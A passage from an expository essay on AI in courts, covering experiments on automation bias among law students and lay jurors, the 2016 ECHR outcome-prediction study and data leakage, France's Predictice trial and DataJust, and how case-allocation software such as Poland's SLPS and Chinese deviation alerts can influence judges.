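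*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 206 students from nine American law schools. Each student read three legal complaints, answered factual questions about them and judged whether the plaintiff should win. Some students had a one-sentence AI summary, some had AI highlighting in the text, some had both and some had neither. Highlighting alone cut the average time from more than 22 minutes to under 16, and the share of correct answers was between 85% and 88% in every group.

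The students with AI help were also as likely as the others to scroll to the end of the complaint, and they gave similar opinions of its merits. That is mildly reassuring, because automation bias should make people read less. But the experiment used only complaints whose AI summaries two lawyers had both rated as ready to publish. Of the 100 complaints sampled, 58 met that standard, and 9 had summaries that neither lawyer approved. The experiment shows that good AI assistance can save time without reducing accuracy, but it didn't test what students do with a bad summary.

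### What wrong advice does to lay people

Agudo and colleagues did test wrong advice. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards either guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and contradicted the witnesses in the third. Half the participants saw the AI's rating before they gave their own, and the others gave their own first. Both groups also had to confirm or change the AI's rating. These are the results for the case in which the AI was wrong:

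| | Saw the AI's rating first (76 people) | Judged first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right in their own judgment | 28 (37%) | 49 (66%) |
| Right when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 26 (34%) | 32 (43%) |
| Accepted the AI's wrong rating | 15 (20%) | 10 (14%) |
| Changed it to "medium" | 35 (46%) | 32 (43%) |

Very few people accepted the wrong rating, so counting only acceptances would have shown little automation bias. But the rating did harm, because many people who rejected it chose "medium" instead of trusting the witnesses. Judging first protected people only until they saw the AI's rating. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw it and only 32 were right afterwards. The final difference between the groups was too small to be statistically significant.

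The second experiment had 260 participants and nine easier cases, and the AI was wrong in three. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who had seen the wrong rating put the probability of guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 for those who had not. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the average was 71 for people who had seen the wrong rating and 80 for those who had not. Once everyone had seen the AI's ratings, only about 30% of each group gave the right answer in all three cases the AI got wrong.

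A shift of ten points may be rational, because the participants didn't know how accurate the AI was and it might have had evidence they lacked. But a verdict has to rest on the evidence before the court, and many participants gave the wrong answer in cases the researchers had deliberately made easy. The main weakness of the experiments is that almost none of the participants had legal training and their answers had no consequences.

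Other experiments with lay people found weaker effects. *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend, then showed them a program's prediction and let them revise their own. People changed their predictions in 7% of cases. This figure probably understates the program's influence, since people had no reason to change a prediction that already matched the program's. Participants had also been told that the program was right 68% of the time, which may have made them cautious. When they did change a prediction, they more often switched to predicting that the defendant would not reoffend.

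In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted better than people who didn't, but still worse than the algorithm alone. According to Agudo and colleagues, participants were more likely to follow the algorithm when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. Some of their deference was therefore justified and some was prejudice, and an overall measure of reliance would mix the two.

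*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) tested whether people favour a judge's opinion over an AI's when the two disagree. About 3,500 people in Japan, where citizens sit with professional judges and help decide sentences, read about a murder case in which one recommended prison and the other a suspended sentence. Participants showed no preference for the judge's opinion, even in cases with mitigating circumstances, where the researchers had expected them to side with the judge. A professional judge may therefore do little to counter bad advice from an AI to lay members of the court.

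### Can both sides of the dispute be right?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence from courts does not suggest over-reliance. They think the frequent overrides and the declining influence of Virginia's tool should calm legal scholars' fears. As an example of those fears, they cite Hannah Ruschemeier and Lukas Hondrich's 2024 article on automation bias in public administration.

Frequent overrides show that judges don't simply rubber-stamp recommendations, but not that they examine each one. In both Dane County and Utah, decision-makers seem to have rejected advice that conflicted with their usual practice. The Dane County commissioner rejected about half of the recommendations for cash bail that he saw but only about one in nine of those for release. That pattern fits the lenient tilt in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment, but Utah's judges rejected most recommendations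 for release, so people don't always find harsh advice easier to reject. Judges can reject advice because it conflicts with their usual practice without noticing that a particular score rests on a clerk's mistake.

Overrides can also be selective. *Decision-makers' Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) distinguishes automation bias from "selective adherence", in which officials follow advice when it fits their existing beliefs and stereotypes. Both can occur in the same court. A judge might accept a wrong "high" score for a poor defendant without question but find reasons to doubt the same score for a rich one, and her overall override rate would still look reasonable.

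The judges in Skeem and colleagues' experiment behaved somewhat like this, and Virginia's sentencing data suggest a similar pattern for race. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia, where risk scores reduced jail time but judges still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. However, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2024 review of 21 articles that found little evidence that risk tools affected racial groups differently, although the reviewers said few of the studies were good.

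The type of output matters too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi excluded document generation from their review, so their reassurance covers scores but not drafts. A judge who disagrees with a score can simply decide otherwise, but if she disagrees with a draft she has to write a replacement, which takes time she may not have. A draft also reflects a selection of facts and arguments, and if it leaves out a witness, nothing in the fluent text alerts her. Drafts can also be consistently one-sided. *Hiding in Plain Sight* found that a ChatGPT model systematically favoured prosecution across more than 140,000 legal memos.

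Some judges already have working habits that would protect them from deferring too much to AI. For *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen held discussions in 2025 with 12 British judges, including five from the UK Supreme Court. One said an assistant might prepare a chronology, but the judge would still go to the individual documents when writing the judgment. Most of the Supreme Court judges said they write their judgments themselves. The three researchers think AI drafting makes more sense in the lower courts, which have far more cases. But judges there also have the least time to check a draft, and finding the facts matters most in those courts.

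No experiment described here gave judges a flawed AI draft and measured how many errors they caught. Until one does, the fear that judges will defer too much to language models is plausible but largely untested, and evidence about risk scores can't settle it.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

The best-supported remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice, but the results conflict. In another 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, people who made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's were more accurate than those who saw it first or not at all. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people trying to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal were less likely to follow wrong advice if they decided first, though they still sometimes followed it. In Agudo and colleagues' experiments, the benefit disappeared once people saw the AI's answer.

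Having judges record a decision before they see the score would still be worth trying in court. If a judge notes "release" but orders cash bail after seeing the score, the defence can ask what changed her mind. Without the note, neither the defence nor an appeal court can tell whether the score affected the decision, which was the problem in *Loomis*.

Explanations could make people defer to AI more. Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI cut their checking time from 148 to 83 seconds per document and increased their trust in the summaries. Faster checking and greater trust are good if the summaries are accurate, but symptoms of automation bias if they aren't. Two people are far too few to establish either effect, but the study is a reason not to assume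 that explanations make readers more critical.

The evidence for warnings is indirect. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' participants knew the program's accuracy and rarely changed their predictions, but they also had to decide first, so it is unclear which of the two mattered. In a second study, the researchers told participants after each case whether the defendant had reoffended. This feedback didn't make people more likely to follow the program, even though the program was slightly more accurate than real judges. Wisconsin has required written cautions about COMPAS since 2016, but none of these experiments tested whether such cautions change the sentences judges impose.

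Skeem and her colleagues suggest training judges to recognise how their own biases interact with a risk score, but they didn't test this. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash ran a randomised trial with judges in Pakistan, which is a better source on training, though it concerns a generative AI tool and not risk scores. Giving judges more time should help in principle, because automation bias is linked to heavy workloads, but none of the experiments above varied how much time judges had.

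Lawmakers' main remedy for this deference is human oversight. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) notes that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names automation bias and requires human oversight to address it, though that oversight depends on people who may have the bias. Public pressure is unlikely to expose weak oversight. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (2026), Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues asked 7,651 people to rate decisions made by a human, an algorithm or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. People saw the algorithm as less fair than the human, but adding a human reviewer removed the gap even when the reviewer did very little.

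Agudo and colleagues propose reversing the usual roles, so that a person decides and the AI gives a second opinion to catch human errors. Another person or a committee would settle any disagreement. This would suit a long trial better than a morning of bail hearings, where courts can't spare another judge for every disagreement. As an easier first step, courts could give their judges closed case files with a planted error, such as a false record of a missed hearing, and count how many notice it.

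## What became of predictive justice in Europe?

While American courts bought software that predicts what defendants will do, much of the excitement in Europe was about software that predicts how judges will decide. Its promoters call this predictive justice, and it uses past judgments to forecast the outcome of a case or the size of an award. A 2016 experiment on the European Court of Human Rights made the idea famous, and the French justice ministry then backed two attempts to use it. Both failed, for more ordinary reasons than the critics' fear of robot judges.

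### The 79% result

*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) used 584 cases: 250 about torture and inhuman treatment (Article 3 of the ECHR), 80 about fair trials (Article 6) and 254 about private and family life (Article 8). The court had found a violation in half of them. The researchers removed the section that announces the result and used a program to predict the result from the remaining text.

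The program used no legal rules. For each article, it counted how often the 2,000 most common words and short phrases appeared in each judgment. A standard statistical method, the support vector machine, then gave each phrase a weight, positive if the phrase pointed towards a violation and negative if it pointed away from one. For a new case, the program multiplied each phrase's frequency by its weight, added up the results, and predicted a violation if the total was high enough. The researchers also grouped phrases that tended to appear in the same cases into 30 topics and repeated the process using those topics. They trained the program on nine-tenths of the cases and tested it on the remaining tenth, ten times over.

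These are the shares of correct predictions:

| What the program used | Article 3 | Article 6 | Article 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases from the court's account of the facts | 68% | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| Topics | 78% | 81% | 76% | 78% |
| Both | 75% | 84% | 78% | 79% |

In 2017 a French senator, Jérôme Durain, cited the last figure in a written question to the justice minister, saying that a tool had made decisions similar to the court's in 79% of cases.

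The result is less impressive than it sounds. The sample was balanced so that guessing would be right half the time, but outcomes in real courts are rarely so evenly split. As with risk scores, a program can look accurate by always giving the most common answer, such as "violation" in a court that finds one in 80% of its judgments. The sample also left out most of the Strasbourg court's work. In 2015 single judges turned away about 78,700 applications, while the court gave 891 judgments on the merits. The court's public database doesn't contain the applications that fail at that first stage, so a program trained on it can't learn to identify them.

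The program seems mostly to have learned which kinds of complaint succeed. Any Strasbourg lawyer already knows, for example, that a state that fails to enforce its own courts' judgments usually loses under Article 6, and that a prisoner who complains that a long sentence is inhuman usually loses under Article 3. Some correct predictions had little to do with the merits. In several cases where someone had died, the program correctly predicted no violation of Article 3, but the court had focused on the right to life in Article 2 and rarely considered Article 3 separately.

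### Reading the answer in the question

A bigger problem is that the program read "facts" taken from the published judgment, which judges write when they know the outcome or are deciding it.

Suppose Pavel Horn complains to the Strasbourg court that his lawyer was never able to properly examine the 60,000 messages from his phone. If the court finds a violation, its account of the facts will probably dwell on the lawyer's three refused requests. If it rejects the complaint, the same section may mention that the prosecutor once offered the lawyer a day with the files. A program can pick up that difference, but it is then detecting a decision the court has already made rather than forecasting one. The application form that Horn's lawyer filled in years earlier would contain no such clue.

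Aletras and colleagues used judgments because they couldn't get the applications, and they acknowledged that the court might have tailored its wording to the outcome. They thought the damage was limited, because the court takes its facts mostly from national judgments, has to sound neutral and describes events that the parties seldom dispute. Those are good reasons to doubt that the court distorts the facts, but small differences in emphasis may be enough for a program that counts phrases to predict the outcome.

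They also saw their results as some support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules. The section on the law predicted outcomes worst, with 62% accuracy. This comparison is weak, because 360 of the 584 cases had no such section. The researchers said the court had found those cases inadmissible, which counts as no violation. But only 292 cases in the sample ended without a violation, so this can't be true of all 360.

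Computer scientists call this kind of flaw data leakage, meaning that the material used to make a prediction contains traces of the answer. It is common in research on courts. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) describes a review in which Medvedeva and McBride checked 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 (7%) actually predicted them. Many of the others had "predicted" the verdict from a text that included it. In an earlier, smaller study, Medvedeva and colleagues tested genuine forecasting and found that accuracy was low.

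Language models have added another leak, because a model trained on a judgment and later commentary on it may reproduce the known outcome instead of predicting it. Early experiments for *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of freedom of expression cases, showed that the models had memorised cases, especially famous ones. The study also still takes its facts from the court's own decisions.

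A fair test would give the model only what the parties filed, in cases the court decides after the model's training ends. Today's models are far more capable than a phrase counter from 2016 and might do well on such a test, but a court can't infer that from high scores on old judgments.

### The trial at Rennes and Douai

French interest in prediction grew out of a law of October 2016 that promised to open court decisions to the public. Start-ups hoped to build products on these decisions, and one of them, Predictice, won a public prize for a tool that calculated how much compensation courts award. With the ministry's support, judges at the appeal courts of Rennes and Douai tried the tool in the spring of 2017, although the ministry's account doesn't name the company.

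*Le travail des juges et les algorithmes de traitement de la jurisprudence* (Licoppe and Dumoulin, 2019) gives the best description of the trial (the company is called "PréviCompute" in the paper). Licoppe and Dumoulin interviewed the company's project leader and four judges, about half of those who took part at one of the two courts. The trial lasted about three months and excluded criminal law. Judges could search a large set of appeal rulings on a subject such as dismissal or divorce payments and see statistics on the awards.

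The session began badly. One judge greeted the project leader by saying "the nightmare has arrived". Many judges had software so old that they saw only a degraded version of the program, and visitors from other courts couldn't connect to the wifi. The project leader had expected a lively group exercise, but the judges each sat down and worked alone, as they always do.

All four judges tried the tool a few times and lost interest. They found that it returned too many irrelevant results and didn't let them search properly by the criteria they cared about. To be worth using, a commercial forecast also had to be better than the aids judges already had. Judges at the court's employment division had a spreadsheet, made by colleagues, that suggested compensation for unfair dismissal based on the employee's age and length of service. For personal injury, there was a national reference guide, which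 a judge had started and the national school for judges now teaches.

The ministry agreed with the judges. In its reply to Durain, published in the Sénat's *Expérimentation de la justice prédictive* (2017), it called the approach modern but concluded that the software needed considerable improvement and, as it stood, offered no added value to judges who already had very good tools for analysing case law. *Les juges et la justice prédictive* (2022) describes the judges' opinions as mixed and notes that companies continued to sell predictive software across France.

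The ministry gave no error rate, and Licoppe and Dumoulin's evidence consists of interviews. The trial is therefore good evidence that a handful of willing judges didn't find the software useful, but weak evidence about whether the software's figures were right. A fair comparison would have checked whether the program or the judges' own spreadsheet came closer to the actual awards in closed cases.

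The judges did enjoy comparing their own past decisions with the average. Several looked theirs up, and one told a colleague she had already said he was below it. Such comparisons are harmless and perhaps useful between colleagues, but less comfortable when a court president or an insurance company can run the same search. By 2018 a government bill proposed to punish the ranking of judges, as the MP Fasquelle (2018) noted.

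The old arguments about consistency and independence also applied to the new tool. One judge recalled that around 2008 to 2010, some court presidents had opposed publishing the injury guide because people would criticise judges for not following it. The judges eventually published it so that parties could settle without going to court. They had been able to make that choice about the guide, but Predictice sold to law firms and insurers whether or not judges liked it.

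One of the judges thought this would help injured people. Insurers' first offers tended to be lower than court awards in similar cases, and a victim who could see the courts' figures would know when to refuse an offer. Helping victims in this way was also one reason for the ministry's next project.

### DataJust

On 27 March 2020 the French government authorised DataJust, an algorithm that would extract compensation figures from personal injury rulings. The Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2020-356 du 27 mars 2020* (2020) lists its purposes, which included helping victims and insurers to settle and informing judges setting awards. The justice ministry also wanted to produce an official, free and non-binding scale of awards.

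The decree appeared during the first Covid lockdown, and lawyers were suspicious. In reply to a question in the Assemblée nationale, the ministry said the timing depended only on when the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, had examined the text. A representative of the national bar council said lawyers did not object to the project in principle, but that it offered no guarantees for individuals' rights and that nobody had involved the profession.

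*DataJust* (2022), by the ministry's civil law directorate (the Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau), describes how the work was done. The team collected appeal rulings from 2017 to 2019 and removed those that fell under separate compensation schemes, such as the one for asbestos. Six lawyers then labelled the rulings. For each type of harm on the standard French list, such as pain or lost earnings, they marked what the victim had claimed, what the other side had offered, what the judge had awarded and why. A program learned from these labels to extract the same information from other rulings, and people corrected its output.

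The amount a court awards is often a misleading measure of what an injury is worth. Suppose two patients have the same injury, for which full compensation is €200,000. The first receives all of it. The second would probably have suffered the injury anyway, but the hospital's mistake deprived her of a 30% chance of avoiding it, so the court awards her 30%, or €60,000. A program that uses only the two totals will estimate the injury's average value at €130,000, which is too low for the first patient and more than double what the second is entitled to.

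The team therefore entered by hand the sum each victim would have received without the reduction. Somebody had to read the ruling to do that, which defeated much of the purpose of automating the work. Other rulings didn't give the victim's date of birth or the medical rating of the injury. Some judges had compensated harms that were not on the standard list, such as lost schooling. Each ruling contained a very large number of relevant details, and there weren't many rulings to learn from.

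Using only appeal rulings also biased the database. It left out people who settled or accepted the first court's award, and awards in appealed cases may not have been typical. American researchers face a similar problem when they can observe only the defendants whom judges released.

On 30 December 2021 the Council of State upheld the DataJust decree, rejecting a challenge from La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group. Two weeks later the ministry dropped the project anyway, according to ActuIA, a news site that cited the magazine *Acteurs Publics*. The reported reasons were the incomplete database and the resources the ministry would have needed to study and prevent bias.

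In *Justice prédictive DataJust*, Hetzel (2022) asked the minister why the experiment had ended, what it had cost and whether the ministry meant to keep the data, which the decree required it to delete. The question lapsed unanswered when his parliamentary term ended on 21 June 2022. On the same day, the directorate presented its own assessment at a seminar on injury law. It concluded that extensive human supervision was still essential and that current techniques could not guarantee fully reliable results.

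DataJust failed, but the French ministry deserves credit for how it ended the project. After spending two years and a lot of lawyers' time on it, the ministry decided not to give judges figures it couldn't vouch for. Wisconsin, by contrast, brought COMPAS into its courts before anyone had validated it there, and its Supreme Court responded with a written warning.

### Germany, Catalonia and Estonia

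German courts chose an easier task, helping judges process large numbers of similar claims. The higher regional court in Stuttgart faced thousands of nearly identical claims from owners of diesel cars with manipulated emissions controls. Its assistant, OLGA, which it developed with IBM, sorts the appeals by features such as engine type so that judges can deal with similar ones together. In passengers' claims for compensation for delayed flights, Frauke, a prototype for the local court in Frankfurt, extracted the flight details from the files and offered the judge passages from earlier judgments to choose from.

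Neither tool forecasts who will win, which makes mistakes easier to catch. A judge can check a flight number against the file in seconds, but nobody can check a 70% chance of success in a single case. The danger is that one passenger's claim may have an unusual fact the software doesn't look for, so the software groups it with a hundred ordinary claims and supplies a standard paragraph for rejecting it.

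Catalonia has relied on a different kind of prediction for longer than any of these projects. Its prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to rate the risk that a prisoner will, for example, reoffend violently or break the conditions of leave. The rating feeds into decisions about leave and parole, and prison staff can override it. RisCanvi therefore resembles COMPAS and the PSA, and it should face the same questions about whether prisoners can see and correct the inputs and how often staff override the rating in practice. Serious violence after release is uncommon, so RisCanvi also shares the weakness of the PSA's violence flag.

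Estonia's "robot judge" was never a real project. In 2019 the American magazine *Wired* reported that the country was designing one to decide small claims of up to €7,000. The story suited Estonia's reputation for digital government, and it became a common example in articles and lectures on AI and law. In 2022 the Estonian justice ministry publicly denied it. The ministry was interested in automating procedural steps but had no plan to replace judges with AI.

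### What courts wanted instead

Of the 33 states that answered CEPEJ's October 2025 survey, 46% (about 15) had generative AI in their courts, but none mentioned using it to estimate case outcomes. Of those that had it, 52% mentioned tools customised for the courts, and some of these also had standard products.

The survey can't show that European courts have given up prediction altogether. It covered generative AI, so a statistical tool like RisCanvi would not appear in the answers. It also relied on members of CEPEJ's network, who may not know what individual judges type into a chatbot. But its results fit what happened in France, where official policy has explicitly moved from using AI for forecasting to using it for writing.

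The Ministère de la Justice's *L'IA au service de la justice*, a 2025 report to the minister, sets predictive justice aside in its foreword as a hackneyed subject. It says the ministry should take up predictive justice only to demonstrate its limits and combat any harmful effects. According to the report, the argument over replacing judges made professionals wary of AI in general and left little room to discuss its other uses. The report's working group collected 60 possible uses from the ministry's staff and prioritised 12. The main proposal is a secure assistant for all judges and staff that can search, summarise, draft and, later, transcribe.

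France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, the Cour de cassation, had already gone in this direction. In 2019 it built software to anonymise judgments before publication, and in 2020 it built a tool to help send appeals to the right civil chamber. In December 2025 the government announced a dedicated AI team. According to the Ministère de la Justice's *Création d'une direction de programme dédiée à l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the team would have a separate product group for each use and include people who work in the courts.

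Technical failure explains only part of this change. Even an accurate forecast saves a judge little work. If she learns that 79% of similar applicants won, she still has to establish the facts, apply the law and answer the loser's arguments, and she can't give the forecast as a reason for her decision. A chronology of a 900-page file saves her hours of work she has to do anyway. Language models could produce one, while the tools of 2017 could mainly produce statistics about other cases.

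Forecasts are much more useful to the parties. Somebody deciding whether to accept €40,000 from an insurer wants to know what a court would probably award, and doesn't need legal reasons for the number. DataJust was supposed to provide that information officially and free of charge. Without it, private companies sell the forecasts, and their regular customers include insurers. A subscription is easy to justify for an insurer that handles thousands of claims, but probably not for a person who will be injured once in her life.

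## Can whoever controls the software influence judges?

Whoever controls a court's software can influence judges without asking anyone for a favour, because the software assigns judges to cases, selects what they read and shapes how their superiors see their work. Even courts that have no interest in forecasts use software in these ways.

Whoever controls the software could influence Pavel Horn's burglary case at several points. An allocation program picks the trial judge, so its settings can decide whether he gets a strict one. The research tool ranks earlier burglary sentences, and the judge will probably read only the first ten results. When she enters a draft sentence, another program may flag it as unusual. A dashboard counts how many cases she finishes each month. The organisation that stores her drafts, searches and statistics may also be able to change the software overnight.

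None of this requires an instruction about Horn, but EU law on judicial independence covers more than instructions. In July 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a dispute over disciplinary bans on two Juventus officials. The Verwaltungsrichter:innen-Vereinigung's *EuGH* (2026) explains that the rules on judges' status must also prevent indirect influence that could steer their decisions. The protection applies to pressure from any outside body. The court gave a sports federation as its example, and the same reasoning could cover a software supplier.

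### Poland's random draw

Polish court presidents and heads of division used to assign cases from an alphabetical list of judges. The justice ministry said this left room for manipulation, and in January 2018 it replaced the list with the System of Random Allocation of Cases, known by its Polish initials SLPS. Radio Kraków reported at the launch that courts entered the names of their judges and the numbers of new cases, central servers ran a draw once a day, and the head of division printed the result.

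According to Pytlewska (2020), in *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw jako gwarancja bezstronnego prawa do sądu*, Poland's random draw for assigning cases to judges was meant to provide transparency, equal workloads and impartial proceedings, with no human involvement in the draw. But the law that introduced it also gave the justice minister more power to appoint and dismiss court presidents. The minister therefore gained influence over court presidents while taking case allocation away from them.

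The draw does not give every judge an equal chance. *Algorytm losowania utworzony na podstawie dokumentacji analitycznej v111* (2021), a version of the algorithm's documentation from April, defines the "cost" of giving a judge a case as her current workload in that category. The program leaves out judges whose allocation rate, the share of new cases they are supposed to take, is zero. Rules published on gov.pl, the government's website, then narrow the list. Three judges enter the draw from a list of five or six, and two enter from a list of three or four. If the list has two judges, the less busy one normally counts twice, giving her a two-thirds chance. A lone judge gets the case without a draw. Workload appears to decide who enters, and when the list has three or more judges, everyone who enters has the same chance.

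Suppose Horn's court has six judges and uses these rules, so the three with the lowest workloads enter the draw. An ordinary case counts as 1 point and a fraud case as 3. Then somebody reduces the weight of a fraud case to 2:

| Judge | Ordinary cases | Fraud cases | Workload if fraud = 3 | Chance of getting Horn | Workload if fraud = 2 | Chance of getting Horn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 2 | 40 | 1/3 | 38 | 1/3 |
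| B | 36 | 2 | 42 | 1/3 | 40 | 1/3 |
| C | 39 | 2 | 45 | 1/3 | 43 | 0 |
| D | 16 | 10 | 46 | 0 | 36 | 1/3 |
| E | 44 | 2 | 50 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| F | 40 | 6 | 58 | 0 | 52 | 0 |

The change replaces Judge C with Judge D in the draw, although the random number generator works correctly either way. If C often gives burglars probation and D never does, whoever changed the weight has made prison more likely for Horn, perhaps without meaning to.

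The skew doesn't last, because D's workload rises with each new case until another judge takes her place. Over a year the weights should spread the work fairly evenly, which is a good reason to have them. But Horn has only one trial, and for him it matters which judges can be drawn that day. Anyone who can see the workloads can rule out half the judges in advance, and might register a case a day early or late to get a better set of candidates.

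Some weighting is unavoidable, since a fraud trial takes longer than a shoplifting case. Gajda-Roszczynialska, in *System ważenia spraw*, agrees that counting cases is a poor measure of work, but points out that SLPS introduced its case weights without wider debate. In 2018 Poland even told CEPEJ that it had no case-weighting system.

### Can anyone check the draw?

The ministry at first refused to release the algorithm. Fundacja ePaństwo, a Polish civic group, challenged the refusal in court, and in 2021 the Supreme Administrative Court treated the algorithm as public information. The government has since published descriptions of several versions, including gov.pl's *Dokumentacja analityczna* (2021) and *Dokumentacja analityczna* (2025), the latter covering the version in use since June 2025. According to the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, the ministry has refused to publish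 the source code.

Documentation shows how the program is supposed to work, but outsiders still have to trust that the servers run that program. Eticas found no quantitative study of the draws, only qualitative evidence that they may not be random, which is not enough to accuse the ministry of rigging them.

If the ministry published the eligible judges and their workloads for every draw, researchers could use statistics to check the results against the rules without seeing the source code. In 900 draws among the same three judges, each should get about 300 cases, and chance would be very unlikely to give one judge 360. This test could expose a faulty random number generator but not a biased weight, so auditors would also need a record of who changed each setting and when.

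The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union in a case with the invented name *Rowicz*. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*, the governing college of a Warsaw court released a judge from cases already assigned to her, and SLPS then drew a replacement. The court that asked for the ruling said the release broke national law. It also objected that a minister had built the system, that nobody could inspect the code, and that the judge had no remedy. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* (2025) gives the referring court's questions in full.

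EU Law Radar points out that a random draw can hide an earlier irregularity. If a court president removes an inconvenient judge and a computer picks her successor, the result looks like chance because the interference took place before the draw. Advocate General Spielmann took a similar view when he advised the court in March 2026. He accepted random allocation as long as safeguards prevent arbitrary use and undue interference, but he objected to rules that let a college take cases from a judge without set criteria or stated reasons.

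Spielmann did not think the judge needed her own right of appeal, provided a court could review the allocation in the case itself. That condition matters in Poland, where national rules limited what an appeal court could do about a flagrant breach of the allocation rules. *Opinion of Advocate General Medina* (Medina, 2024) addressed those limits in an earlier reference to the court.

The court ruled on 15 October 2026. Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026) reports that the court held that a bench drawn by SLPS counts as an independent and impartial tribunal where the first judge had asked to be released, even if that judge has no legal remedy against the reassignment. The court also said that the system should operate under transparent rules that rule out arbitrary use and interference by unauthorised people.

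Poland has reduced the system's role. In October 2025 the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, announced that SLPS would draw only the reporting judge in three-judge panels. The court president would set rules for choosing the other two, after the court's college had given its opinion. Żurek complained that drawing all three had judges "running between hearings" and caused delays (300Polityka, 2025). Opponents see a political motive. *Suwerenność narodu vs. liberalna jurystokracja* (2025), a polemic against Poland's post-2023 government, refers to the "liquidation" of random allocation in criminal cases.

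Żurek's practical complaint sounds plausible, but his solution gives some discretion back to court presidents, whose power over panels was the problem in *Daktaras v. Lithuania*. Published rules for choosing the two other judges would reduce that risk if they left the president no choice in individual cases, for example by requiring a fixed rota.

### Similar cases and deviation alerts

After the draw, software can still affect how the judge sees the case. A search tool needs a rule for which burglaries count as similar, which might depend on the value of the goods, the offender's record, or whether anyone was at home. It also needs a rule for ordering the results. Suppose 200 earlier cases match Horn's and half the offenders got probation. If the tool puts judgments from higher courts first, and appeals mostly concerned severe sentences, the first ten results may include eight prison sentences.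 The judge would then get a misleading picture of how common prison is, even though every case is real.

China has taken this kind of guidance further than most countries. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes the country's Same Type Case Reference system, which uses software to find and analyse comparable cases and draft judgments. The paper links the wider "smart court" programme to the government's ambitions in AI, its wish to strengthen the courts' legitimacy, and pressure to handle huge numbers of cases in a standard way.

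The Supreme People's Court's 2020 guiding opinions require judges to search for similar cases in certain situations, including when a case lacks clear or settled rules, when it is going to a committee of senior judges, and when a court president or division head asks for a search. Judges look first at the Supreme People's Court's official "guiding cases", then at its other judgments, and then work down through the lower courts. They must follow a matching guiding case unless it conflicts with newer law, but other similar cases are only for reference. If a party relies on a guiding case, the court must state in its judgment whether it followed that case and why.

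That last duty is good for defendants because it lets them argue about a search result. A deviation alert, by contrast, compares a draft sentence with the sentences in similar cases and warns if the gap is too large. Courts in Jiangsu province, for example, have built a platform that warns of unequal judgments in similar cases. If burglars like Horn usually get 10 to 18 months and his judge drafts six months, such a program could flag the draft before she signs it.

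Supporters of alerts argue that Horn's sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case. Two judges in neighbouring courtrooms may punish the same burglary very differently without knowing it. An alert can reveal the difference, catch a mistake such as an overlooked conviction, and make it harder to hide a bribed decision. A judge who has good reasons for a six-month sentence can still explain them in writing.

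Critics reply that the judge has to take time to defend an unusual sentence but not the usual one. With a full day of hearings, she may choose the usual ten months to avoid the extra work. Her superiors also have power over the outcome. Under Supreme People's Court rules from 2015, a court president who disagrees with a panel in a case that may conflict with earlier judgments can't overrule the panel directly. But the president can send the case to the court's adjudication committee, whose decision binds the panel.

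Alerts can also narrow the range of normal sentences without anyone deciding that the law should become more uniform. Suppose seven past sentences were 6, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 22 months, and a program flags anything more than 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of spread) from the average of 14. It would flag 6 and 22 but accept 7 and 21. If judges give 7 and 21 instead of 6 and 22 the following year, the spread narrows, and the recalculated limits exclude 7 and 21 too.

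The Supreme People's Court's December 2022 opinion on AI may not fully answer the critics, because it allows AI results to inform the supervision of judges as well as their decisions. It lists deviation alerts and automatic case allocation among the uses it supports. The opinion also says that AI may not replace judges however advanced it becomes, that its results are only for reference, and that judges may decline its help. But a judge who is free to ignore an alert may still have to explain her decision to the court president who reads it.

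Who receives the alert therefore matters most. An alert that only the judge sees, together with the earlier cases, works like a colleague's question, but one that also goes to someone who can delay the judgment or affect her promotion resembles the power of the "registrations judge" in *Hann-Invest*. There seems to be little published evidence on how often Chinese judges change a sentence after an alert, so both sides are arguing mainly from incentives.

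### Counting a judge's cases

Output measures can influence a judge's rulings, though they look less threatening because they don't mention the result of any case. Suppose Horn's lawyer asks for an expert to examine the prosecutor's search software, and granting the request would delay the trial by two months. A judge who refuses will look better on a dashboard that counts finished cases, but the refusal harms equality of arms between the defense and the prosecution.

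The effect is stronger if the numbers determine a judge's pay. *AI and Judicial Independence* (Popotas, 2026) lists performance-related salaries and cuts to court budgets once the software arrives among the ways AI-based reforms could unduly influence judges. The weights from the Polish example also matter here, because judges who hear fraud trials look slow if a ministry gives those trials too few points.

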